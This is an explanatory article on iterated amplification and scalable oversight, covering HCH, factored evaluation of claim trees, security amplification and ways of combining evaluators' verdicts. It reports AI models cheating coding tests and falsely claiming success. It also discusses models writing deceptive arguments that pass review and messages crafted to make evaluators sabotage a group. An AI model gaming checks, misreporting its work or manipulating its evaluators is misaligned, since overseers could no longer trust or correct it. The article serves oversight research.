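# Iterated amplification: judging a hard argument in parts that no single evaluator reads whole

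## Why a judgement might have to be split, and where the idea came from

Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train AI systems to do tasks that people cannot judge alone. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. A new model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and it helps the person with the next, harder question. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), set out the main ideas in essays from 2014 on. OpenAI published early experiments in 2018, with Christiano as a co-author.

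Iterated amplification is one kind of scalable oversight, a set of methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the term that reflect slightly different worries: a 2016 definition by Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which human attention is scarce, and a 2022 definition by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which the system may be better than its supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that either problem can prevent effective review, because an agent can work too fast to follow or outside the reviewer's expertise. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there was no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production as of October 2026, so the case for these methods rests on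 theory and limited trials.

### When people's verdicts run out

A model learns from a training signal, a measure of how well it did. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) lists the usual sources of this signal. Sometimes a program can compute a score, as in a game of Go. Otherwise, a person can do the task for the model to imitate, or judge what the model did. These methods all fail for some tasks, and one of OpenAI's examples is designing a complicated transit system.

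Suppose a city asks a model to design a transit system and gets back a hundred-page plan. The ridership forecast on page 12 determines how often the trains run, and therefore how many the city must buy and the budget on page 90. The official marking the plan has one afternoon. She might read every page and still miss that the forecast assumes an absurd growth rate. A tunnelling engineer would catch a bad gradient but may know nothing about municipal bonds. Waiting to see whether the trains fill up would take years, and the training run needs a verdict now. So the official marks the plan on her general impression, and a model trained on her marks learns to write plans that make a good impression.

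Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on this problem, described it in a 2019 talk using the example of whether to have laser eye surgery. One adviser says the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, another says the operation pays for itself over ten years, and both answers sound reasonable to a layperson. The patient cannot check the result before deciding, and he cannot check the full reasoning because he lacks the expert's knowledge, which is why he asked.

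More training on human approval may make things worse. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that such training removes the errors people notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers do not look. They cite developers' own results on impossible coding tasks, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that models hand in bad work on hard tasks, but not that reviewers miss it, and Bowkis and colleagues grant that many such errors are fairly easy to catch at present. The hidden errors are still a prediction, but a reasonable one, because training that rewards approval cannot penalise errors nobody noticed.

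Christiano thought people could study the problem without any AI. In *Human arguments and AI control*, a blog essay also on Arbital, he imagines physicists "helping" an undergraduate predict the outcome of a new high-energy experiment. The physicists do not care about the student or the truth. The student has little time and even less background, and controls only what the physicists get paid for. The question is whether he can arrange the payments so that his prediction is nearly as good as theirs would be if they cared. If he can't, there may be conclusions that a capable system can reach but can never justify to the person it works for.

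Iterated amplification addresses this with two independent ideas. The first is to split the judgement among several evaluators, meaning any people or models whose job is to judge something. The city could do this without AI by giving the forecast to a demographer, the tunnels to an engineer and the budget to an accountant. The second idea is bootstrapping, which starts from unaided human judgement and uses each AI system to supervise a slightly more capable successor. Bootstrapping doesn't require splitting, since a model could read the entire plan alongside the official and tell her what she had overlooked.

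### Bootstrapping an overseer

Christiano wrote about bootstrapping first, in December 2014. He was interested in approval-directed agents, which choose whatever action their overseer would rate most highly. An agent like this can be only as good as the ratings, so it needs a very smart overseer, which is hard to find.

His answer was to give the overseer more time to make up for its lower intelligence. A weak overseer that thinks for a long time can supervise an agent slightly smarter than itself. That agent, given enough time, can then supervise a slightly smarter one. The process continues until the available technology, rather than the overseer's ability, limits how smart the next agent can be.

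In his version, the overseer is called Hugh and the agent is called Arthur. An action's rating is whatever Hugh would say if someone stopped Arthur and asked Hugh to rate it. Hugh can't rate every action, so he rates some of them, and the training process fits a model that predicts his ratings of the others. Hugh may consult Arthur while deciding on a rating. Arthur's replies are also actions, which Hugh can rate, again with Arthur's help. At the start Arthur knows nothing, so Hugh is effectively alone. As the ratings accumulate, Arthur becomes a useful assistant, the two together judge better than Hugh did alone, and Arthur then trains on these better ratings.

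The scheme depends heavily on the agent being only slightly ahead of its overseer, because more thinking time may not close a large gap. And if Hugh approves a bad habit early on, he will later be taking advice from an assistant that has it. Current plans to have AI systems do safety research on their successors depend on the same conditions. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, Agent 0 helps produce the evidence that Agent 1 is not secretly pursuing its own ends, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. Agent 0 must be trustworthy, and the hope is that small steps in capability will keep each agent able to do the research its successor requires.

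By October 2016 Christiano had replaced the terms "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification", which he found too broad, with "capability amplification". He also defined the idea more precisely. A policy is a rule that determines what output to give for each input. Capability amplification uses a policy A, usually by running it many times, to build a better policy A⁺ within some time limit.

His example was whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A cannot answer this when asked directly. A person with access to A first asks how solubility is measured, and learns that it is the amount that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. She got a better answer from the same A by knowing which smaller questions to ask and what to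 do with the replies.

Christiano called a policy "reachable" if a chain of such improvements leads from a policy that does nothing to that policy. An "obstruction" is a limit that amplification cannot take any policy past. If there is one below the level of ability that people want from AI, the method cannot reach that level.

A⁺ is slower and more expensive to run than A, so distillation trains a single model to give A⁺'s answers directly. In 2018, OpenAI called alternating amplification and distillation "iterated amplification". Many writers prefer "iterated distillation and amplification", or IDA, and *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* confirms that the names all refer to the same scheme.

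### Humans consulting HCH

Amplification can start from a policy that does nothing, written ∅. Amplifying it once gives ∅⁺, which is a person working alone, since the helper is useless. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, a person who can consult copies of a person working alone. Each further round adds a layer of people. Under some technical assumptions, the sequence approaches a limit very like what Christiano had described in January 2016 under the name HCH.

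HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans consulting HCH". It describes a person with a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if he had the machine. In effect he consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, without end. Christiano offered this as the best precise specification he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

The structure is easier to see as a tree. Here is a small piece of one for the transit plan, cut off at a depth of two:

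- Is this transit plan sound?
  - Is the ridership forecast credible?
    - What yearly growth does the forecast assume?
    - How fast has the city grown over the past ten years?
  - Does the budget cover the trains that the timetable needs?
    - How many trains does the timetable need?
    - How many trains does the budget pay for?

One person answers each question. The four at the bottom each look up a number and pass it upwards. Suppose two of them report that the forecast assumes growth of 4% a year and that the city has been growing at 1%. The person judging the forecast decides that it is not credible and reports this to the person at the top, who can reject the plan without opening page 12. Each person is paused while waiting for a reply, so the answers seem to arrive at once.

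A shallow tree of people can do a lot of work. Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives each person 15 minutes and 100 assistants of equal ability, each of whom has 100 more. True HCH continues this way without a depth limit, but a tree that stops at a depth of two already has 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of thought. That is more than a year of full-time work, although nobody spends more than 15 minutes on it.

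Nobody can build HCH, so training has to approximate it. One version replaces the perfect copies with an algorithm that predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm's predictions. Such a system cannot be more capable than the predictor inside it, and Christiano did not know whether it would be as capable. A trained model cannot do everything the ideal tree can. For example, the tree could play perfect chess by trying every line of moves, as *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* observes, but no model trained to imitate it could do the same.

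Iterated amplification also depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that many workers who each see only a small part of a hard question can answer it together. For the method to keep improving, the hypothesis must hold at every level of difficulty. A model that can answer very hard questions can help with a still harder one only if somebody can divide that question into pieces the model can manage. There might be no such division, or the person in charge might not be clever enough to find one, and an observer could not tell these two failures apart.

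Enough people passing notes in this way can carry out any computer program, so if the tree fails, it must be because people working in short stints could not come up with the right program. The deepest doubt about the approach is whether they could do so for subjects that normally take years to learn.

### Finding an answer and checking one

A tree of this kind can produce an answer or judge an existing one. OpenAI's main example in 2018 was producing a plan to defend a computer network. A person divides the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, and the workers' combined output is the plan. More recent descriptions tend to focus on judging. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, presents iterated amplification as a way to break up hard evaluation problems.

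Ought worked on the judging side, under the name factored evaluation. In Stuhlmüller's demonstration, the question was whether Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to make an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp, could have worked. One expert had read the Wikipedia article on it and answered honestly. Another tried to trick the judge, who had not read the article. One answer was that the plan had fundamental flaws, and the other was that military commanders had opposed it. The two looked about equally plausible, so the judge asked for the best argument separating them, and then how strong that argument was. This led to the television programme *MythBusters*, whose makers had built a small boat from the material. The next question was whether they had thought the idea would work at full size. The rival answers to this came with quotations from the article, and the choice was easy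 because one quotation reported the makers' doubts about an aircraft carrier.

In its stricter form, factored evaluation means judging an argument by giving each step to an evaluator who does not see the other steps. Ought (2020) tested this with experts who had read a text and laid out the argument in advance. The evaluators therefore only had to judge whether a step held, without working out how to divide the problem, which is the hard part of finding an answer.

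Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, compare this to the distinction in computer science between problems a computer can solve quickly (the class P) and problems whose solutions it can check quickly (the class NP). Few people could work a simulated robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. The transit plan is harder to check because its flaw may be too subtle for the official to detect, and if another model points to a supposed flaw, she may be unable to tell whether the criticism is right.

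Christiano suspected that the gap between constructing arguments and judging them was superficial. A group with a reliable way of judging arguments could also construct them, by proposing steps and keeping the ones that pass. If he was right, solving the problem of judging would solve much of the problem of constructing. But judging would then also involve most of the difficulty of constructing, including what to do about concepts too complicated for any one evaluator to grasp.

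Debate is an oversight method in which two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. They take turns making short statements, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors because only one can win. Ought notes that the judge usually reads the whole debate before declaring a winner, whereas in factored evaluation each evaluator handles only one step. The debate can stay short because the models follow one line of dispute and leave the others unexplored.

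Someone still has to judge the pieces. Experts may disagree, for example, about how much we can learn about one city from the growth of another, even when that is the only question in front of them. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful as long as people can judge each piece correctly more easily than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of the research tasks they care about.

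## Splitting an argument into steps that can be judged separately

Before several people can share the judging of a long argument, someone has to split it into small questions. Ought did this by writing each argument as a claim tree, with the main claim, or root claim, at the top, the subclaims that support it underneath, and the evidence for each subclaim at the bottom. Each evaluator gets a single step, which consists of one claim and whatever directly supports it.

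The writer starts with the root claim, which has to be definite enough to be true or false. "The transit plan is sound" is too vague, because two people could agree on every fact in the plan and still disagree about whether it is sound. Ought's experts had to be at least 90% sure whether a root claim was true or false before they could use it. The writer then lists subclaims that would together establish the root claim, divides any that are still too hard to judge, and attaches evidence to the ones at the bottom. In Ought's trees, the evidence was quotations from a text. A second expert who had read the same text rebutted particular steps with further quotations, for example by restoring the context of a misleading quotation.

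Finally, each step becomes a question. If a claim rests on subclaims, the evaluator assumes that they are all true and estimates how likely the claim would then be. If it rests on quotations, the evaluator answers a question that Ought worded as "Given these quotes, how likely is the subclaim to be true?" Each answer is a probability from 0% to 100%. Assuming that the subclaims are true lets people work separately, because whoever judges the top of the tree can leave checking the subclaims to other evaluators.

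### An example with six steps

Suppose the transit plan proposes a new metro line and argues that it will pay its way by 2036. The figures here are invented. A claim tree for the argument might look like this:

- Root claim: In 2036, fares on the new line will cover its running costs.
  - A. The line will carry at least 29 million passengers in 2036.
    - A1. It would carry 20 million a year if it opened today.
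      - Evidence: The buses it will replace carry 20 million passengers a year.
      - Rebuttal: Some of their stops are more than a kilometre from any planned station.
    - A2. Ridership will grow by 4% a year until 2036.
      - Evidence: Bus ridership in the city has grown by 4% a year since 2023.
      - Rebuttal: The city reopened four bus routes in 2024, and its population has grown by only 1% a year over the past decade.
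  - B. The average fare will be at least $2, in 2026 prices.
    - Evidence: A single ticket will cost $2.50, and passes will bring the average down to $2.
    - Rebuttal: The council has promised free travel for children.
  - C. Running costs will be at most $55 million a year, in 2026 prices.
    - Evidence: A line of the same length in a neighbouring city costs $52 million a year to run.
    - Rebuttal: That line has no tunnels.

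The tree has six steps, and six people could judge them without speaking to each other. Their answers might be:

| Step | Question for the evaluator | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If A, B and C are true, how likely are fares to cover running costs? | 95% |
| 2 | If A1 and A2 are true, how likely is the line to carry 29 million passengers in 2036? | 95% |
| 3 | Given the evidence and rebuttal, how likely is A1? | 75% |
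| 4 | Given the evidence and rebuttal, how likely is A2? | 20% |
| 5 | Given the evidence and rebuttal, how likely is B? | 85% |
| 6 | Given the evidence and rebuttal, how likely is C? | 80% |

The first two steps are mostly arithmetic. Twenty million passengers growing at 4% a year for ten years becomes 29.6 million, and 29 million passengers paying $2 each bring in $58 million, which is more than $55 million. Step 4 is weaker, because the reopened routes probably explain much of the recent growth in bus ridership, so the evaluator doubts that this growth will continue for a decade. At 1% growth, the line would carry about 22 million people and earn $44 million, which is $11 million short.

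The evaluator of step 4 does not need to know these facts about the line's finances. The evaluator of step 1 is right to answer 95% even though the root claim is probably false, because she was asked only whether it follows from the subclaims.

She does have to consider what the tree leaves out. Suppose the writer had omitted C and argued from ridership and fares alone. The obvious objection is that the argument leaves out the cost of running the line, but no passage in the plan would contain that objection. Ought allowed only quotations as rebuttals, so its second expert had no direct way to point out a gap like this. Ought later recommended allowing claims and explanations in rebuttals too.

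### Who writes the tree, and how far to divide it

An expert is the natural choice to write a tree, because she knows what the conclusion depends on. A transport economist would know to ask about passes and free travel before trusting an average fare. But experts are unfamiliar with this kind of writing and make mistakes, which contributed to 8 of the 12 cases in which Ought's process rejected a true claim. An expert who helped write the transit plan also has a stake in the answer.

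The evaluator could divide the argument herself, as the person does in Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement of iterated amplification. She asks about what she wants to know, so an interested party can't choose the issues for her. But she can only ask about things that occur to her, and the city official might never wonder whether the plan's fares and costs are in the same year's prices.

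A model could write trees for thousands of plans at little cost, and Christiano and colleagues expected that a sufficiently sophisticated model might take over the search for subquestions. But if the same model also writes the plan and is rewarded whenever the tree passes, training will favour trees whose weak steps look strong. In the worst case, the model could deliberately write trees that reach a false conclusion without any step that looks wrong. An independent source of rebuttals matters whoever writes the tree, but it matters most when the writer is a model rewarded for passing.

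The writer also has to decide how many layers the tree should have. In Ought's terms, a depth-1 tree attaches quotations directly to the root claim, and a depth-2 tree puts a layer of subclaims between them. Ought went no deeper than that and found that many of its steps were still too complicated for the judges. It suggested larger trees with easier steps. In the transit example, a shallower tree might ask one person to judge the figure of 29 million from all the evidence about buses, stops and population. She would have to both do the compound growth calculation and assess the forecast, and her answer would not show which of the two had gone wrong.

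Deeper trees need many more judgements, though. With three subclaims under every claim, a depth-2 tree has 4 steps and a depth-5 tree has 121. Ought collected an average of 7.5 judgements for each step of its depth-2 trees, and at that rate a single depth-5 argument would need about 900.

Deeper trees also separate facts that need to be considered together. Suppose the four reopened bus routes are the ones with stops far from any station. Then the new line would fail to attract the passengers responsible for the recent growth. Someone who read all the evidence about ridership might notice this. In the six-step tree, one evaluator learns about the distant stops and another about the reopened routes, so neither can notice it. A writer should therefore divide a step when evaluators struggle with it, unless its parts affect each other.

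Ought fixed its trees before the judging began. In the version Christiano and colleagues describe, the person sees each answer before choosing the next subquestion, so she can follow up on a surprising one. If she learned that the city had reopened four routes, she could ask how fast ridership had grown on the others, a question nobody had thought to put in the tree.

A fixed tree has advantages for judging an existing argument. All the evaluators can work at once, and the second expert can look for rebuttals to every step before anyone gives a verdict. Several people can also answer the same question, which makes a disagreement between them easy to locate. At least four of Ought's participants judged each step. If each of them had chosen their own subquestions, they might have disagreed because they had looked into different things. Choosing subquestions along the way works better when searching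 for an answer, because nobody knows at the start what the argument will be.

### How much each evaluator should see

William Saunders, one of the researchers on Ought's experiment, distinguished two kinds of oversight in 2018. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the material as she can. A low-bandwidth overseer may receive only messages from a set small enough that someone could in principle list them all. Longer material has to reach her in pieces, and she can pass parts of it on to others without looking at them.

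An evaluator might receive the question "When did [a] happen?", where [a] stands for an event that she cannot see. She can ask another evaluator about [a], who may also see only a fragment. Nobody reads the whole question, which is spread across the messages between evaluators.

This awkward arrangement is meant to make evaluators harder to manipulate. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines many copies of himself working together on a problem. If one copy had a rare lapse, the others could correct it. An argument that could persuade him to sabotage the group is more dangerous, because it would persuade the other copies too. He calls any series of messages with this kind of effect an attack. Security amplification means combining evaluators into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

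He starts from the idea that an attack needs a minimum complexity. Very short, plain questions are unlikely to corrupt anyone. If the group can break every question into pieces below that minimum, no evaluator sees anything complex enough to be an attack. An attacker would then need an input that still does damage after the evaluators have split it up, which should be harder to find. Building a group out of such groups should raise the difficulty again.

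To make this precise, Christiano needed a measure of complexity. He imagined a procedure for picking questions at random, and let µ(Q) be the probability that it picks the question Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so the less likely a question is, the more complex it is. Half of the time, the procedure picks some larger question at random and then picks one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. A subquestion that is useful for many larger questions will therefore come up often, and counts as simple. "When did [a] happen?" helps to answer whether [a] caused the Great Depression, and also whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

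If each question has N subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than the question it came from as long as no single larger question accounts for more than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that lead to it. With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1 in 32, so someone who sees only the subquestion should have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which larger question it came from. Step 1 of the transit tree fails this test because it contains the root claim. Christiano was sure that his definition was not the right one and expected people to find a better one. Still, it captures the idea that a good subquestion should reveal little about the argument it serves, which "make the questions shorter" misses.

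Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, just two words allow 10⁸ combinations, and seven or eight allow 10³⁰. People could test the smaller limit. Christiano estimated that ten people could produce about two million candidate attacks in a year. Some deliberate effort would make these at least 10 to 1,000 times more likely to work than random questions, which makes a search equivalent to 100 million random questions feasible.

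Step 4 of the transit tree is more than forty words long, so a low-bandwidth evaluator could not read it all at once. To judge it, she would have to connect the reopened routes with the rise in ridership. A person who reads both facts together makes that connection without any method. If the facts reach different people in fragments, someone must have worked out in advance which fragments to compare and how.

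Some abilities are lost when a task is split into steps. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the approach, gave the example of translation. A person who speaks French and English can translate a sentence without being able to explain how, so she cannot divide the work into explicit steps. Christiano accepted that quality would fall if nobody saw the whole sentence. After enough rounds, the system might not know French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He still proposed dividing tasks, and letting the system use outside expertise, such as human translators, where it could do so safely.

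The proposal works only if enough of these restricted evaluators can still solve hard problems together, which Christiano left as an open question. Saunders concluded that low-bandwidth oversight loses a main attraction of the original idea, that an AI system could learn to reason by following people. Instead, people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the system would learn from the result. This made him more nervous about whether the approach would work.

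A group of evaluators can also be unsafe even if each member is safe. One evaluator might ask what the user wants, and another might ask which action is best according to those wants. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they produce a system that single-mindedly pursues a rough guess at the user's values, which is one of the outcomes its designers were trying to avoid. Christiano thought that the person dividing the task would have to understand this danger and avoid it. In a later note, he conceded that his message-passing scheme could not provide security on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

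The high-bandwidth version is the sensible choice for an argument like the transit plan. Its evaluators need to understand ordinary facts about buses, and a consultant's report is unlikely to contain a sentence that makes them sabotage the evaluation. Ought's judges read claims and quotations in full, so its experiment provides no evidence about the low-bandwidth version. Tight limits on what each evaluator reads are worth their drawbacks only when the material comes from a system that is much better at persuasion than its evaluators are at resisting it.

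### Formal proof as the limiting case

Both B and C include the words "in 2026 prices" so that the amounts in them can be compared. Suppose the writer had left those words out, and the plan gave its fares in 2036 prices but its costs in 2026 prices. One evaluator would find good support for a $2 fare, and another for costs of $55 million. The evaluator of step 1 would compare $58 million with $55 million and approve. All three would have done their jobs properly, but the conclusion could be wrong because the two sums were in different years' prices.

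A step is self-contained if its claim means the same thing to everyone who works on it and the evaluator has all the information that could change her judgment. She also needs a standard for deciding when the support is sufficient. Ordinary arguments meet these conditions only roughly, but a formal proof meets them exactly, because its language has fixed definitions and a computer checks each step against fixed rules.

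Lean is a language of this kind. As Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026), it has a small trusted component, the kernel, which must check every proof. The kernel does not need to understand the subject or why a step is there.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It was 17 million lines long, more than anyone could read in a day, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

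Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the kernel accepted all 175,187 files. A second checker, which other programmers had written independently, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend and found no errors. That checker took less than 28 minutes in a similar test at MIT, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

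Formal proofs also have an exact counterpart to the question "if these subclaims are true, how likely is the claim?" *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components. Most of the difficulty lies in one estimate about prime numbers. The proof's creators had the computer check that the Riemann hypothesis follows if that estimate is assumed. This check corresponds to step 1 of the transit tree, except that the answer is yes rather than 95%.

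Once the steps were checked, people only had to confirm that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It is easy to get such a statement wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean, however, the natural numbers include 0, so a version stated for the natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

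The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. Its formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit Alpöge's proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined the statement carefully, and two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was the one in Mathlib.

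Other results are harder to confirm. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, but the code for about 38 of them did not state the main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have thought the main result had been verified.

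The checker can also be wrong. De Moura writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents had become very good at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel. The developers responded by supplying four more checkers. One comes with a proof that it is consistent, which assumes that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Using several checkers helps because two programs by different people are unlikely to have the same bug. Using several human evaluators gives weaker protection, since people with the same background may well make the same mistake.

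The root claim of an informal argument can also differ from the question people want answered. The root claim in the transit tree is about whether fares will cover running costs, but the council may want to know whether the city can afford the line, which also depends on the cost of building it. Even if all six verdicts were correct, they wouldn't settle that question. Informal arguments also have problems that Lean removes. Words can be ambiguous, as when "passengers" might mean people or journeys. No rule determines how much three years of bus data support a ten-year forecast, so one careful evaluator might answer 20% and another 50%. And the argument ultimately rests on reports about the world, which can be wrong, whereas a formal proof starts from agreed axioms.

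The most serious difference is that new information can overturn an informal step. In Lean, a theorem that follows from certain assumptions still follows when someone adds more. Ought found that a claim could seem more than 60% likely to someone who had read only a short quotation and less than 10% likely to someone who had read the full text. An evaluator who sees only one step can't know what else is in the text, and depends on someone else to find anything that would change her judgment. In the transit tree, the evaluator of step 4 would probably have accepted growth of 4% a year if nobody had told her about the reopened bus routes.

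## Combining the separate verdicts into one

The six evaluators of the transit tree answered 95%, 95%, 75%, 20%, 85% and 80%, but the city needs a single verdict on whether fares will cover the new line's running costs. Ought used the weakest-link rule, which accepts an argument only if the evaluators judge every step likely to hold. If "likely" means at least 50%, the 20% answer makes the argument fail regardless of the other five.

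The city could also multiply the answers, which gives about 9%. Both rules reject the argument here, but only because one step is so weak. Suppose the bus company shows that ridership on the older routes alone grew almost as fast, and the evaluator of step 4 raises her answer to 75%. Every step is now above 50%, so the weakest-link rule accepts the argument, but the product is only 35%. The gap widens as arguments get longer. Ten steps at 95% each would pass almost any weakest-link test, but if they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

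### What each rule assumes

Suppose the evaluators' answers are correct probabilities, and call 100% minus an answer the doubt about that step. The chance that all the steps hold then lies between two limits:

100% − (sum of the doubts) ≤ chance that all steps hold ≤ lowest answer

The chance that every step is correct reaches its upper limit if the doubts overlap completely, so that the weakest step fails whenever any other step does. It reaches its lower limit if no two steps ever fail together. For ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct, the limits are 50% and 95%. A weakest-link test uses only the upper limit. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the correct chance if the steps are independent.

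The steps of the transit argument are not quite independent. If the council cut fares, more people would ride, so the claims about fares and ridership tend to be false in different circumstances. If the ridership claim has an 80% chance of being true and the fares claim 85%, the chance that both are true is 68% if they are independent, but it could be as low as 65%.

Engineers face the same choice when they argue that a system is safe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building such arguments, multiplies the confidence in each subclaim when a claim follows deductively from independent subclaims. Otherwise it adds up the doubts, which avoids overstating confidence but is often very conservative. A hundred steps at 95% confidence have doubts adding up to 500%, which gives no useful lower limit on confidence in the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests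 adding up doubts for small arguments whose steps are all close to certain.

Both rules assess the argument, not its conclusion. The line might carry only 25 million passengers and still cover its costs, because its running costs turned out to be $45 million. A product of 9% is therefore a reason to distrust the argument, but it doesn't mean the line has a 91% chance of losing money. Both rules also penalise backup evidence. If the writer added a survey of commuters as another step supporting the ridership figure, the product could only fall, even though either the survey or the bus data might be enough to support the figure.

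Multiplying also requires each number to cover only its own step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) covers models that score each step of a solution to a maths problem. If a score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest works reasonably well. But some of these models estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer from that step. Each score then already covers the later steps, and using only the last score works better. The transit tree would have this problem if the evaluator of step 1 forgot to assume that the subclaims were true. Her answer would already include her doubts about ridership, and multiplying would count them twice.

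The product also favours short arguments, since every extra step multiplies it by a number below one. This gives a writer who wants a high product a reason to leave steps out. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested this bias towards short arguments by deleting one step from a solution, having a model score what was left, and putting the shortened solution among 31 others. Choosing by the product led to a switch to the shortened solution more often than choosing by the geometric mean, which corrects for length. This held in all 14 combinations of scoring model and test, by about 10 percentage points on average, although three of the differences were not statistically significant.

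### Letting someone decide

The city could instead give all the answers to a person or a model and let them decide. In the amplification scheme of Christiano and colleagues, the person who asked the subquestions does this. She can recognise that the commuter survey is a backup and ignore an objection that doesn't matter. If the evaluators give reasons as well as numbers, she may also notice that the reopened bus routes are the ones with distant stops, which no single evaluator could see.

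*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this to mathematics. A language model rewrites a proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and reasoning, and checks each module separately. The checker reports typos and harmless ambiguities as well as real errors, so a strict weakest-link rule would reject many good proofs. A "calibrator", another call to the same model, reads all the reports and decides which matter, following instructions on how strict to be.

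This method caught about 90% of the faulty steps in 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems. The same model caught roughly as many when reading each solution whole, but the method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps. Removing the calibrator worsened the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. Research papers were harder, and even after eight runs the method missed about 40% of the errors that authors had later corrected. The calibrator also received the steps of the original competition solutions, so the experiment does not show how well a judge would do with only the separate reports.

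Handing the decision to the person has drawbacks. A deep tree could give her more than a hundred reports to read, which would be nearly as hard to judge as the original plan. She might also dismiss the one objection that was right. Persuasion can't change how a fixed rule treats an objection, which matters if the argument comes from a model that is good at persuading people.

### How mistakes add up

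Evaluators make mistakes, and under the weakest-link rule one mistake can decide the outcome. Suppose each evaluator either passes or rejects a step. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the chance of rejecting a sound step, and d the detection rate, the chance of rejecting a flawed one. Assume that mistakes on different steps are independent.

A sound argument with n steps passes only if none of the n evaluators raises a false alarm, which has probability

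(1 − f)ⁿ.

An argument with exactly one flawed step passes if the evaluator of that step misses the flaw and the other n − 1 evaluators raise no false alarm. The probability of this is

(1 − d)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose an argument is accepted only if every step passes its own check, and the checks err independently. If each check wrongly rejects a sound step 5% of the time, a sound argument passes about 60% of the time with 10 steps but only 0.6% of the time with 100. If a check catches a flawed step 60% of the time, an argument with one flawed step passes about 25% of the time with 10 steps and 0.25% with 100. The rule therefore rejects nearly every long argument, sound or flawed.

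Dividing the first formula by the second gives (1 − f)/(1 − d), which does not depend on n. In this example, a sound argument is about 2.4 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. If half of the arguments are sound and half have one flaw, about 70% of the accepted ones will be sound. Longer arguments are accepted less often, but acceptance is equally good evidence that they are sound. Arguments with several flaws are easier to catch, because each flaw gives the evaluators another chance.

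The obvious remedy for false alarms is to give each step to several people. If five independent evaluators judge every step and the majority decides, a false alarm requires three of them to make the same mistake, which happens about 0.12% of the time. A sound 100-step argument now passes about 89% of the time. But the majority improves detection only from 60% to about 68%. The city could also reject a step when fewer than three evaluators object:

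| Reject a step if | False alarms | Flaws caught | Sound argument passes (10 steps / 100 steps) | Argument with one flaw passes (10 steps / 100 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the only evaluator objects | 5% | 60% | 60% / 0.6% | 25% / 0.25% |
| at least 3 of 5 object | 0.12% | 68% | 99% / 89% | 31% / 28% |
| at least 2 of 5 object | 2.3% | 91% | 80% / 10% | 7% / 0.9% |
| anyone of 5 objects | 23% | 99% | 8% / almost never | 0.1% / almost never |

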